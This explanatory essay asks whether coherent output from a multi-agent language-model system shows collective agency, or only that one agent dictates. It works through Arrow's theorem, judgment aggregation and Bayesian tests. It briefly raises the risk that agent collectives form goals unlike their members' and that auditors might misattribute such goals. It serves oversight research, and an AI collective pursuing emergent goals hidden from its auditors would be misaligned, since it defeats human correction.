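# The dictator confound in coherence evidence for collective AI agency

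## Coherence as evidence that a group is one agent

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI models, usually language models with separate instructions, work on a task together. Some of these systems are coherent, meaning that their answers fit together as well as one careful person's would. Researchers in philosophy and AI safety ask when such a system has become an agent in its own right, with goals that may differ from those of its members, and coherence looks like evidence that it has. The dictator confound weakens this evidence, because a system will also behave coherently if one member decides everything.

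A hypothetical system of five language-model agents, A to E, advises a company about an unreliable supplier and has to answer three linked questions. All five agents accept that the company should switch suppliers exactly when the answers to the first two questions are both yes, but they otherwise disagree.

| Agent | Will the supplier miss its deadline? | Would a missed deadline do serious damage? | Should the company switch? |
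|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no |

The system answers yes to all three questions, and the answers do not contradict each other. Two quite different logs would fit them. In one, the agents vote on the first two questions, yes wins three to two and four to one, and the system derives the third answer from those results. In the other, agent A reads what the other agents have written, sets it aside and submits its own view. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell which had happened.

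Anyone who has to predict or correct the system needs to know whether the group is one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes the risk that simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent whose capabilities and goals differ from those of any individual. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives fully automated corporations as a possible example. Testing each member separately could miss the problem. Conversely, an auditor who mistakes A's dictatorship for group agency will search the interactions of five agents for a bad goal that belongs to one of them.

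### The terms

An agent prefers x to y if it would choose x when it could have either. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, its preferences form a cycle, and none of the three options is its best because for each one there is another it prefers.

Coherence here means consistency among a system's choices or judgments, such as having no preference cycles or contradictions. Some papers use the word more loosely. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), it means forming a unified whole. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) applies the word to single agents, where it means that an agent's survey answers predict how it acts in a later interaction. A system could be free of contradictions and still lack coherence in either of these senses.

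A profile is the full list of the members' preferences or judgments on one occasion, like the table above. An aggregation rule is a function from each profile to a group preference or judgment. The rule need not be a formal procedure. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) include the informal ways animal groups settle on a direction of travel. By the same reasoning, a free discussion among language models has an aggregation rule even if nobody wrote one down, though only roughly, because the models' outputs vary from run to run.

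Dictatorship is an aggregation rule under which the group's judgment in every profile is that of one member, the dictator, who is fixed in advance. The term does not imply force or intent, and getting its way once does not make an agent a dictator.

A group can be incoherent even when each of its members is coherent. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The panel then adopts the median estimate for each quantity: 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros. But 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The five agents in the table would also be incoherent as a group if they decided all three questions by majority vote, because the result would be yes, yes and no. A group's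 coherence therefore needs an explanation. Dictatorship is one possibility, and under the conditions of Arrow's theorem and later results that build on it, dictatorship is the only rule that guarantees coherence.

A group agent is a group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them rationally. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for any intentional agent. It must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on its environment to bring about what it would like, given how it represents things. List considers firms and states plausible group agents. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are striking workers, who coordinate their actions but remain individual agents. List adds that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its direction, so conflict inside a system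 does not by itself count against group agency.

In an AI system with several agents, an orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to the others and usually writes the final answer. A worker carries out tasks the orchestrator assigns.

### Why coherence looks like a mark of agency

The case for coherence rests on a behavioural view of agency, which holds that a system is an agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Daniel Dennett, as quoted by List, defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by interpreting it as having beliefs and desires. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this view to groups, counting a group as a collective agent if viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts them. They contrast a well-synchronized team with a random assortment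 of individuals who each pursue their own course.

Predicting a system's choices from its goals depends on coherence. Suppose an observer has watched a system choose x over y and y over z. If the system has a stable goal, it should choose x over z next, and the observer can check. If it chooses z over x instead, no ranking of the options fits all three choices, and the observer has no goal to attribute. An agent in the behavioural sense will therefore be coherent, allowing for some mistakes, but it does not follow that every coherent system is an agent.

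The backward inference needs care even for a single system. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything fits the description of an agent that values every outcome equally, since such an agent has no reason to do one thing rather than another. No behavior can contradict that description, so it doesn't help predict what the system will do.

List accepts the behavioural criterion only as evidence. For List an entity is an agent if it meets the three conditions, and our success in interpreting it as an agent is a good sign that it does. Jørgensen and colleagues, for their part, say that rational, goal-driven behaviour may not be all there is to the philosophical concept. The confound causes trouble on either reading. If A decides everything, treating the five-agent system as one rational agent will predict its answers very well, and there really is a rational agent behind them. The prediction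 succeeds without showing whether that agent is the group or A. (Philosophers dispute whether a group under one member's rule might be a group agent all the same. For the calculation that follows, "group agent" means a system whose members jointly shape the views it acts on.)

### The confound in numbers

A coherence test examines only the system's outputs. If the system always gives the answers of one member, A, the test measures A's coherence, and the system passes any test that A would pass alone. A longer or harder test does not fix this, because a sufficiently rational A would pass it too.

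Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. In its odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{group agent} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{dictated} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{group agent})}{P(\text{dictated})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{group agent})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dictated})}$$

Suppose a true group agent passes a certain test with probability 0.90 and a dictated system passes it with probability 0.95. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.95. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the system pass ends with 48.6% on the group agent and 51.4% on the dictated system. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two it is, and it slightly favours the dictated system.

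Those figures are invented, but the dictated system would probably do at least as well as the group, because A only has to agree with itself. A group has to reconcile five sets of views, and the GDP panel shows how easily that goes wrong. On this assumption, a long clean record lowers the probability of the group hypothesis further. Twenty passes in a row, if they are independent given either hypothesis, would multiply the odds of a group agent by about 0.34, reducing its probability from 50% to about 25%. With a careless dictator, a long clean record would instead raise that probability.

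Coherence is still evidence against the agents being uncoordinated, which may be why it seems to be stronger evidence of group agency than it is. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, that the five agents are an uncoordinated collection which passes with probability 0.10, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. After a pass, the probability of the uncoordinated collection falls to about 5%, while the group agent rises to 46% and the dictated system to 49%. An observer who hadn't considered the dictated system would have raised the probability of the group agent from 50% to 90% on the same result.

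The dictator confound already applies to scores from real evaluations of five-agent groups. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) covers 1,980 runs in which five language-model agents deliberated, across 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and 11 configurations of leading models. One of its measures is a group-level index of intersubjective consistency, which is roughly how well the members' agreements on the underlying considerations match their agreements on what to do. Discussion raised the index only slightly, mostly on tractable questions and less on ethically contested ones. A large gain would have suggested better reasoning, but it would not have shown whether the members had persuaded each other or had all deferred to one member.

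A group may also be coherent without being an agent or having a dictator. Agents that run on the same underlying model may agree because each would have given the same answer alone. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority stance that a multi-agent system reached on each issue with the answer the underlying model gave when queried directly, and found consistently high agreement. Discussion often pulled the group towards the model's prior position even when the agents had started from different evidence and stances.

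### Which observations would help

Evidence separates two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. When all five agents want the same thing, any sensible aggregation rule returns what they want, so the observer learns nothing about who decides. The useful observations come from cases where members disagree.

Disagreement among the agents is not quite enough to distinguish a voting group from a dictatorship. In the supplier case, the agents in the table disagree, yet the vote and A's decree both yield yes, yes and yes. Suppose an experimenter gives B new evidence, so that B answers no to the first question and therefore no to the third. Under the voting procedure, the answer to the first question becomes no by three votes to two, and the system advises against switching. If A dictates, the system still recommends a switch. Suppose the probability that the system advises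 against switching is 0.90 if it votes and 0.05 if A dictates. Observing that advice multiplies the odds in favour of the group hypothesis by 18, which raises its probability from 50% to about 95%. If the system still recommends a switch, the probability falls from 50% to about 10%, and either result shifts the odds more than twenty passes on a coherence test would.

Anyone testing the dictator hypothesis has to name the dictator beforehand. Whenever five agents split over a yes-or-no decision, at least one of them wanted the answer that won, so finding an agent that got its way is no evidence of a dictator. The hypothesis to test is that a particular agent, A, gets its way on this question and on the others, whatever the rest want.

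### Dictators and orchestrators

A dictator is an agent whose preferences prevail, and a workflow diagram doesn't show which agent that is, if any. The orchestrator may not be the dictator, even though it assigns the tasks and has the last word. Orchestrator is a position in the workflow, and a system can have an orchestrator without a dictator, or the reverse.

An orchestrator that only counts votes and records the result has no say in the decision, but other designs give it more discretion. In the experiments of *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a "representative agent" receives its peers' responses and is instructed to review them all and reach a single coherent conclusion. The instructions do not specify how much weight to give each response. The agent could follow the majority or its own opinion, and its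 conclusion could be equally coherent either way, because it is instructed to produce a coherent one.

The design in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* places tighter limits on any one agent. A planner, an executor and a critic have conflicting goals, and an output advances only when the agents with veto authority accept it. An agent with a veto can block a result it dislikes, but it cannot force its own preferred result past another agent's veto.

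An agent's prominence can mislead in the same way. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a collective AI project in which an agent called PHASEONE[big] was a major coordinator but not the project's sovereign author. It warns that observers may single out a visible leader for blame when the collective agency came mainly from elsewhere.

A dictator can also arise in a system with no orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026) models the final belief of a group of deliberating language-model agents as a weighted average of their initial beliefs. In this model, a dictator is an agent that has all the weight on every question. Bause and colleagues found that the weight often went to one or a few agents, mainly those more confident than their peers. But the weights changed with the question, so an agent that dominated one discussion did not necessarily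 dominate the next. If one agent were always much more confident than the others, the same mechanism could make it a dictator, or close to one.

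## Why consistent group choices can require a dictator

Majority voting is the obvious way for a group to decide without a dictator, but it can produce a preference cycle even when every member is coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the standard example in 1785. Three members rank three options:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

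Members 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so x beats y by two votes to one. Members 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y beats z, and a transitive group would then prefer x to z. But members 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

The group could hide the cycle by voting on two options at a time and dropping the loser, but then whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If x meets y first, x wins and then loses to z. If y meets z first, y wins and then loses to x. If x meets z first, z wins and then loses to y.

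With three members, three options and no ties, each member has six possible rankings, so there are 216 profiles. A coherent rule assigns one of the six rankings to each profile, so there are about 10<sup>168</sup> coherent rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that Condorcet and his successors studied particular rules one by one. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down some modest conditions and asked which rules satisfy them. With three members and three options, only the three dictatorships do, one for each member.

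### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem applies to a finite group with at least three options. Its conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of transitive and complete rankings. (A ranking is complete if it compares every two options.)
- Coherent output: the group's ranking is also transitive and complete.
- Unanimity: if every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
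- Independence: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how the members rank x against y.

Only dictatorships satisfy all four conditions. Arrow allowed ties. With ties, a dictator settles every pair on which it has a preference, and the other members can affect the group's ranking only where the dictator is indifferent. The version here leaves ties out, as does *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005).

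Independence is the least obvious of the conditions. Suppose the members of Condorcet's group change their rankings, so that member 1 now has y, x, z, member 2 has z, x, y and member 3 has y, z, x. Nobody has changed their mind about x against z. Under independence, the group can't change its mind about x against z either. Majority voting complies, since z beats x by two votes to one both times. A points system, with two points for a best option and one for a middle option, does not comply: x and z tie on three points each in the original profile, while in the new one z leads x by three to two. (Most ways round the theorem give up independence.)

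Arrow required a rule to work for every possible combination of members' preferences (unrestricted domain), even though a group has only one at a time, because people choose a rule before they know what the members will want. An engineer who writes the instructions for a multi-agent system is in the same position, at least if the agents could come to disagree in any way.

### The proof

A coalition is any set of members. It is decisive for x over y if the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the others want. By unanimity, the whole group is decisive for every pair of options. A dictator is a coalition of one that is decisive for every pair. The proof starts with the whole group and shrinks it to smaller decisive coalitions until one member is left.

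A coalition is weakly decisive for x over y if the group prefers x to y whenever everyone in the coalition does and everyone outside it prefers y to x. A single profile where the members split this way and the group prefers x to y is enough to establish weak decisiveness, because independence requires the group to rank x and y the same way in every other profile with the same members on each side.

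#### Decisiveness spreads from one pair to all pairs

Suppose that a coalition C is weakly decisive for x over y, and let z be any third option. Take any profile in which everyone in C prefers x to z, while the other members rank x and z however they like. Now move y, without touching anyone's preference between x and z. Members of C put y between x and z, and everyone else puts y at the top. In this altered profile:

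1. The group prefers x to y, because everyone in C does, everyone else prefers y to x, and C is weakly decisive.
2. The group prefers y to z, because every member does.
3. The group prefers x to z, by transitivity.

Moving y did not change any member's preference between x and z, so by independence the group also preferred x to z in the original profile. C is therefore decisive for x over z, not just weakly decisive.

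A mirror-image argument replaces x with z. Suppose everyone in C prefers z to y. Members of C put x between z and y, and everyone else puts x at the bottom. The group prefers z to x by unanimity and x to y because C is weakly decisive, so it prefers z to y. C is therefore decisive for z over y.

A coalition that is decisive for one pair is therefore still decisive when a third option replaces either member of the pair. Repeating this step shows that the coalition is decisive for every pair, including the original one in reverse. For example, a coalition that is decisive for x over y is also decisive for x over z, then for y over z, and then for y over x.

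#### A decisive coalition contains a smaller one

Suppose that C is decisive for every pair and has at least two members. Split it into two parts, C1 and C2, with at least one member in each, and give the members Condorcet's rankings:

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | x | y | z |
| C2 | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

Everyone in C prefers y to z, so the group does too. The group must also rank x against z. If it prefers x to z, then C1 is weakly decisive for x over z, because only C1 ranks x above z. By the spreading argument, C1 is then decisive for every pair. If the group prefers z to x, it must also prefer y to x, because it prefers y to z. Only C2 ranks y above x, so by the same argument C2 is decisive for every pair.

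Either way, part of C can do everything that C could. If that part has two or more members, the same argument applies to it again. With five agents, it takes at most four splits to reach a single agent, who is the dictator.

Condorcet's cycle is the main reason consistent group choices can require a dictator. A coherent rule has to break the cycle somewhere, and wherever it does, one bloc gets its way against the other two. With only two options, no cycle can arise, and majority voting among an odd number of members satisfies all the conditions.

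### The same problem with judgments

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to the supplier system described earlier, because that system answered questions and did not rank options. Legal scholars had noticed a similar difficulty in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) proved a theorem about it in *Aggregating sets of judgments*.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. P is the claim that there was a valid contract, and Q is the claim that the defendant breached it. The defendant is liable exactly when P and Q are both true.

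| | P | Q | P and Q | not (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", a result known as the discursive dilemma. Another of List and Pettit's examples is starker than the court case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise wins by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

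List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies to any agenda, meaning a set of claims to be judged together with their negations, that contains P, Q and "P and Q". ("P or Q" or "if P then Q" would do in place of the conjunction.) No rule for such an agenda can always give complete and consistent group judgments if it also meets these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every profile of complete and consistent judgments.
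- Anonymity: swapping the members' judgments among them never changes the result.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a claim depends only on the members' views on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The table nearly proves this. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a claim depends only on how many judges support it, and the same rule applies to every claim. P, Q and "not (P and Q)" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, completeness commits it to "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. Any larger odd number of judges can produce a similar profile, with a bare majority for each of the three claims. With an even number, a tie on P is enough, because P and "not P" then have equal support and the court must treat them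 alike.

The result so far excludes dictators because it requires anonymity. List and Pettit noted that giving one person the authority to decide everything would solve the problem. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later dropped anonymity, kept the other conditions, and found that only dictatorships satisfied them, as List (2009) reports in *The theory of judgment aggregation*.

Systematicity is a strong condition. A court violates it by requiring every judge's vote to find a defendant liable but only one judge's vote to clear the defendant, and nobody would call that court irrational. Arrow assumed only independence, which allows different standards for different claims. Dietrich and List proved a closer counterpart of Arrow's theorem, which also uses independence and unanimity. They showed that when the claims on the agenda have rich enough logical connections, a rule must be a dictatorship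 if it satisfies those two conditions, accepts every profile and always gives complete and consistent judgments.

Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is then a special case, because a ranking is a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y". In Condorcet's example, member 1 accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". Member 2 accepts only "y is better than z", and member 3 only "x is better than y". If the three claims member 1 accepts replace P, Q and "P and Q" respectively, the members' answers match the judges', apart from the order of the members.

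### Which questions force a dictator

For rankings, majority voting can produce inconsistent results once there are three options, which is also when Arrow's theorem starts to apply. But for judgments, Dietrich and List (2005) point out in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* that majority voting can be inconsistent on an agenda that still allows other rules to meet the counterparts of Arrow's conditions.

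Describing these agendas requires two definitions. A set of claims is minimally inconsistent if the claims cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them leaves the rest consistent. An example is {P, Q, not (P and Q)}. One claim conditionally entails another if the first, combined with other claims on the agenda, entails the second. Those other claims must be compatible with the first claim and, separately, with the denial of the second. For example, P conditionally entails "P and Q" with the help of Q.

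Dietrich and List's theorem requires three things of an agenda:

- It has a minimally inconsistent set of at least three claims.
- It has a minimally inconsistent set, possibly a different one, that becomes consistent when an even number of its claims are negated.
- A chain of conditional entailments leads from any claim on the agenda to any other. Dietrich and List call this path-connectedness.

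The court's agenda has the first two properties. {P, Q, not (P and Q)} has three members, and negating P and Q makes it consistent. For an agenda like this, Dietrich and List proved that systematicity on its own leaves only dictators and inverse dictators, an inverse dictator being a member whose every judgment the group reverses. (An inverse dictator is no use to the court, since reversing judge 2's answers gives "not P", Q and "P and Q". It would work for rankings, because a ranking turned upside down is still a ranking, but it violates unanimity.)

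The court's agenda is not path-connected. Path-connectedness matters because it lets a coalition's power spread from one proposition to another, as in Arrow's proof. Suppose a coalition is strong enough to make the group accept P, and P entails R when combined with claims that everyone accepts. If the coalition's members accept both P and R and everyone else rejects both, the group will accept P and the shared claims, so it must accept R or contradict itself. The coalition is therefore strong enough to make the group accept R as well, and the same reasoning applies to each further proposition in a chain of such entailments.

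With rankings, the chains reach every comparison. "x is better than y" leads to "x is better than z", given "y is better than z". That leads to "y is better than z", given "y is better than x", which in turn leads to "y is better than x", given "z is better than x". A coalition strong enough to put x above y is therefore also strong enough to put y above x.

In the court, no chain leads from a negative claim to a positive one. "Not P" leads to "not (P and Q)", which leads only to "not P" or "not Q". The court can therefore set a higher standard for accepting a claim than for rejecting it. It could accept a claim only if all three judges accept it, and reject it otherwise. On the profile in the table, the court would then reject P, Q and "P and Q", which is consistent. The rule gives consistent results on every other profile too, because all the judges accept "P and Q" exactly when they all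 accept P and all accept Q.

This rule is an oligarchy in which all three judges are the oligarchs. A fixed pair of judges could also be the oligarchs, and an oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. Nehring and Puppe (2007) proved in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* that only oligarchies are possible for the court's agenda if the rule is also monotonic, meaning that extra support for a claim never turns the group against it.

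The supplier questions have the same structure as the court's agenda, since the company should switch exactly when the other two answers are both yes. An oligarchy of agents A and B would give the same answers as the system, because both accept all three claims. If B changed its mind, the oligarchy would advise against the switch, as the voting system does. The test described earlier can therefore be strong evidence against a dictatorship of A without showing that all five agents have a say.

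#### A small change to the questions

Nehring and Puppe also studied agendas with a single conclusion whose truth depends on logically independent premises, all of which matter to it. They found that such an agenda allows an oligarchy of more than one member exactly when only one combination of answers to the premises makes the conclusion true, or only one makes it false. For example, "P and Q" is true only when both premises are true, "P or Q" is false only when both are false, and "if P then Q", in the sense used in elementary logic, is false only when P is true and Q is false.

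Suppose the company keeps the same agents but adds a clause to its policy, so that it should switch if the supplier will miss its deadline and either the damage would be serious or a cheaper supplier is available. Three of the eight combinations of answers make the conclusion true and five make it false. Under Nehring and Puppe's conditions, only a dictatorship can now guarantee consistency.

"P exactly when Q" also forces a dictator under these conditions, since two combinations make it true and two make it false. This result depends on monotonicity. Without it, a group of three could accept each claim exactly when an odd number of its members do. This parity rule is always consistent on P, Q and "P exactly when Q", and it satisfies independence and unanimity. But it is a strange rule, because a claim that passes with one supporter fails with two. Dietrich and List's theorem, which does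 not assume monotonicity, excludes this agenda because it lacks the property about negating an even number of claims.

#### Majority inconsistency without a dictator or an oligarchy

Some agendas cause trouble for majority voting and yet allow rules under which all members count equally. Suppose five agents judge these claims:

- The supplier will miss its deadline.
- A missed deadline would stop production.
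- Production will stop.

An agent contradicts itself only if it accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. For example, it can consistently believe that production will stop, perhaps because of a strike, while denying that a missed deadline would stop it. The agents could still vote as they did in the original supplier case, with three votes for the first claim, four for the second and two for the third. The majority would then hold that the supplier will miss its deadline and that this would stop production, but that production will not stop.

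The group can avoid this problem with higher thresholds, accepting each of the first two claims only with at least four votes out of five, and the claim that production will stop with at least three. If four agents accept that the supplier will miss its deadline and four accept that this would stop production, then at least three accept both. Those three must also accept that production will stop, so the group accepts it too. With the votes above, the group would reject the claim about the deadline and remain consistent.

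*Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe 2007) gives the general test behind this example, called the intersection property. It applies to rules that satisfy independence, unanimity and monotonicity. Each claim in a minimally inconsistent set is matched with a coalition strong enough to pass it. The rule is consistent if and only if these coalitions always have a member in common, whichever set and coalitions are chosen. For the group to accept the whole set, the common member would have to accept every claim in it, which no consistent member does. Simple majority voting fails the test when a minimally inconsistent set has three claims, because three majorities need not have a member in common.

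The example depends on reading "would stop production" as a claim about cause and effect. In elementary logic, denying "if P then Q" commits one to P and "not Q", which makes further combinations inconsistent, so the voting thresholds no longer work. More generally, the results depend on the choice of logic. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), Porello showed that majority voting gives consistent judgments in some non-classical logics, while Wen found that a dictatorship theorem still holds in logics where new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

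The table below sets out which rules remain for an odd number of members, given unrestricted domain, coherent output, unanimity, independence and monotonicity.

| Questions | Can majority voting be inconsistent? | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, with no connection between them | no | majority voting and others |
| P, Q, "P and Q" | yes | oligarchies, including dictatorships |
| P, Q, "P exactly when Q" | yes | dictatorships |
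| P, Q, R, "P and (Q or R)" | yes | dictatorships |
| P, "P would cause Q", Q | yes | rules with higher thresholds, and others |
| Rankings of three or more options | yes | dictatorships |

### Infinite groups

The proof of Arrow's theorem ends with one member only because a finite coalition can't keep shrinking forever. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that an infinite group can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann, 1972) explains why, and *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2024) restates the explanation. Under unanimity and independence, the decisive coalitions always form an ultrafilter. So, for example, the members common to any two decisive coalitions are themselves a decisive coalition, and out of any coalition and its complement, exactly one is decisive. In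 a finite group, exactly one person belongs to every decisive coalition, and that person is the dictator, but in an infinite group there may be nobody who belongs to all of them.

An infinite group can satisfy Arrow's conditions without a dictator, but if it is divided into a thousand blocs, exactly one bloc is decisive for every choice. A non-dictatorial rule can also be impossible to compute. Eastaugh describes an infinite group for which any method of computing such a rule would also solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do. Arrow's theorem still holds for any finite group of agents, however large.

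### What the theorems prove

An aggregation rule covers every profile, while a record of decisions covers only the profiles that came up. Majority voting among three members over three options produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 profiles and a proper ranking in the other 204. A group that votes this way and never meets one of the 12 will have a perfect record and no dictator. (Approximate versions of the theorems deal with rules that are consistent in almost every profile.)

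When the domain is restricted, one member's preferences can match the group's in every possible profile without that member controlling the group's choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a committee of three decides by majority vote, and one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting closest, so the two of them always form a majority. Zelig is a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only copies other members' preferences. An unrestricted domain excludes this case because it includes profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both other members and loses the vote.

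Under the theorems, a rule has a dictator if it satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence, and always ranks three or more options coherently. Inferring a dictator from coherence therefore assumes all the other conditions, and a system's final answers alone give little evidence that they hold. Systems can easily violate independence in particular. When the five agents vote on the deadline and the damage and the third answer is derived from those votes, the system advises the company to switch, although only two of the five agents think it should. Its advice depends on what the agents think about the other two questions, which is how it stays consistent without a dictator.

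## What an observed rate of consistency does and does not imply

Testing a real system yields only a rate of incoherence, such as two cycles in 500 trials. Approximate versions of Arrow's theorem and related theorems show that a rarely incoherent rule must be close to a dictatorship or to one of a few other kinds of rule. However, these results depend on assumptions about the members' preferences that AI systems may not meet.

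### How often different rules produce cycles

Suppose each member ranks three options at random, independently of the others, with all six rankings equally likely. When three members vote on each pair of options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. The rate rises with the size of the group and levels off at about 8.8%.

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives the 8.8% as follows. Let a be 1 if the group prefers x to y and −1 if it prefers y to x. Define b in the same way for y over z, and c for z over x. The group has a cycle exactly when a, b and c are equal. The expression (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of a cycle. By symmetry, this is (1 + 3E[ab])/4, where E[ab] is the average of ab. For a single member, the corresponding average is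 −1/3, because the two answers match in two of the six rankings and differ in four. In a large group, the margins of the two votes approach a normal distribution with that same correlation, and the probability of a cycle approaches

$$1 - \frac{3\arccos(-1/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.088$$

The table compares majority voting with some other rules.

| Rule | Profiles with a cycle | Chance of no cycle in 100 random profiles |
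|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, 3 members | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Majority vote on each pair, 5 members | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| Majority vote on each pair, very many members | 8.8% | 0.01% |
| A decides each pair unless the other four members all disagree | 3.9% | 2% |
| Points system with a fixed tie-break | 0% | 100% |
| Dictatorship of A | 0% | 100% |

If the rankings were random, a hundred trials without a cycle nearly rule out majority voting on each pair. They don't distinguish a dictatorship from a points system, which avoids cycles by violating independence. They also don't show that the true rate of cycles is zero, because a system that cycles in 3% of profiles has about a 5% chance of producing none in a hundred trials.

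The fourth rule makes A nearly a dictator, and the group's ranking matches A's in 84% of profiles. The rule still produces cycles more than half as often as a majority vote among five. For example, A may rank the options x, y, z while the other four all prefer z to x but disagree among themselves about y. The four then overrule A only on x against z, which creates a cycle.

Testing more options at once makes a cycle easier to find. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats people as voters ranking a model's responses and shows that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows.

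### From rare cycles to a near-dictator

With three options, a rule for n members that satisfies independence and unanimity but has no dictator must produce a cycle in at least one of the 6<sup>n</sup> profiles. For five members that is one in 7,776, and a tester would need about 23,300 random trials for a 95% chance of detecting a cycle at that rate. For 50 members the minimum rate is too small for any test to detect. This minimum alone therefore does not rule out a large group using a rule that is far from a dictatorship and almost never incoherent.

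In 2002 the mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether such rules exist and showed that none do among those that treat all the options alike. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, extended this result to rules in general, except those that nearly fix the group's preference on some pair in advance. A rule is within ε (epsilon) of another if the two give different results in at most a fraction ε of profiles, with all profiles equally likely. The fourth rule in the table, for instance, is within 0.17 of a dictatorship. Mossel proved that for every ε there is a rate of incoherence, the same for groups of any size, below which a rule satisfying independence must be within ε of a rule that is never incoherent.

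If unanimity is not required, dictatorships are not the only rules of that kind. With three options, the group may also have a fixed favourite or a fixed last choice and rank the other two by any method. A multi-agent system whose instructions always put one option last could therefore have a perfect consistency rate while its members voted on the other two.

In the proof, a member's influence on a pair is the probability that changing their preference on that pair changes the group's. If two members have noticeable influence on different pairs, then fairly often each can change the group's preference on one of those pairs at the same time, and some combination of their rankings produces a cycle. If nobody has much influence on more than one pair, the rule behaves like a vote in a large crowd, which also produces cycles at a noticeable rate unless the group's preference on some pair is nearly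 fixed. In the remaining case, one member has influence on at least two pairs while the others have little, and cycles can be rare only if the group nearly always follows that member.

Mossel's first bound was extremely weak because it required the rate of incoherence to be below exp(−C/ε<sup>21</sup>) for some constant C. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised this threshold to Cε<sup>3</sup> for three options, with a different C. If a rule satisfies independence and its rate of incoherence is below Keller's threshold, it is within ε of a dictatorship or of a rule that breaches unanimity. Keller also showed that the cube is close to the best possible, so halving ε requires about one-eighth the rate.

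Nobody can use this formula to convert an observed rate into a distance from dictatorship, because C is unknown. Keller calls its value "extremely low". Mossel also gives a version with an explicit constant that depends on group size. For five members and three options, it guarantees a distance of at most 10% only if the rate of incoherence is below about three in ten trillion. But a five-member rule that is incoherent in fewer than one profile in 7,776 is never incoherent, so simple counting gives a better bound. The theorems matter more for large groups, where they exclude a whole class of designs. For small groups, calculating the rates of particular rules, as in the table, is more informative.

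### Linked judgments and classifications

Contradictions are more common than cycles if agents vote separately on each of the three supplier questions. Suppose each agent's answers to the first two questions are independent coin tosses. Three agents then contradict themselves as a group in 9.4% of profiles, and five agents in 14.6%. With very many agents the rate approaches 25%, because both premises win a majority in about a quarter of profiles, but only about a quarter of the agents accept both premises, too few to win a majority for the conclusion.

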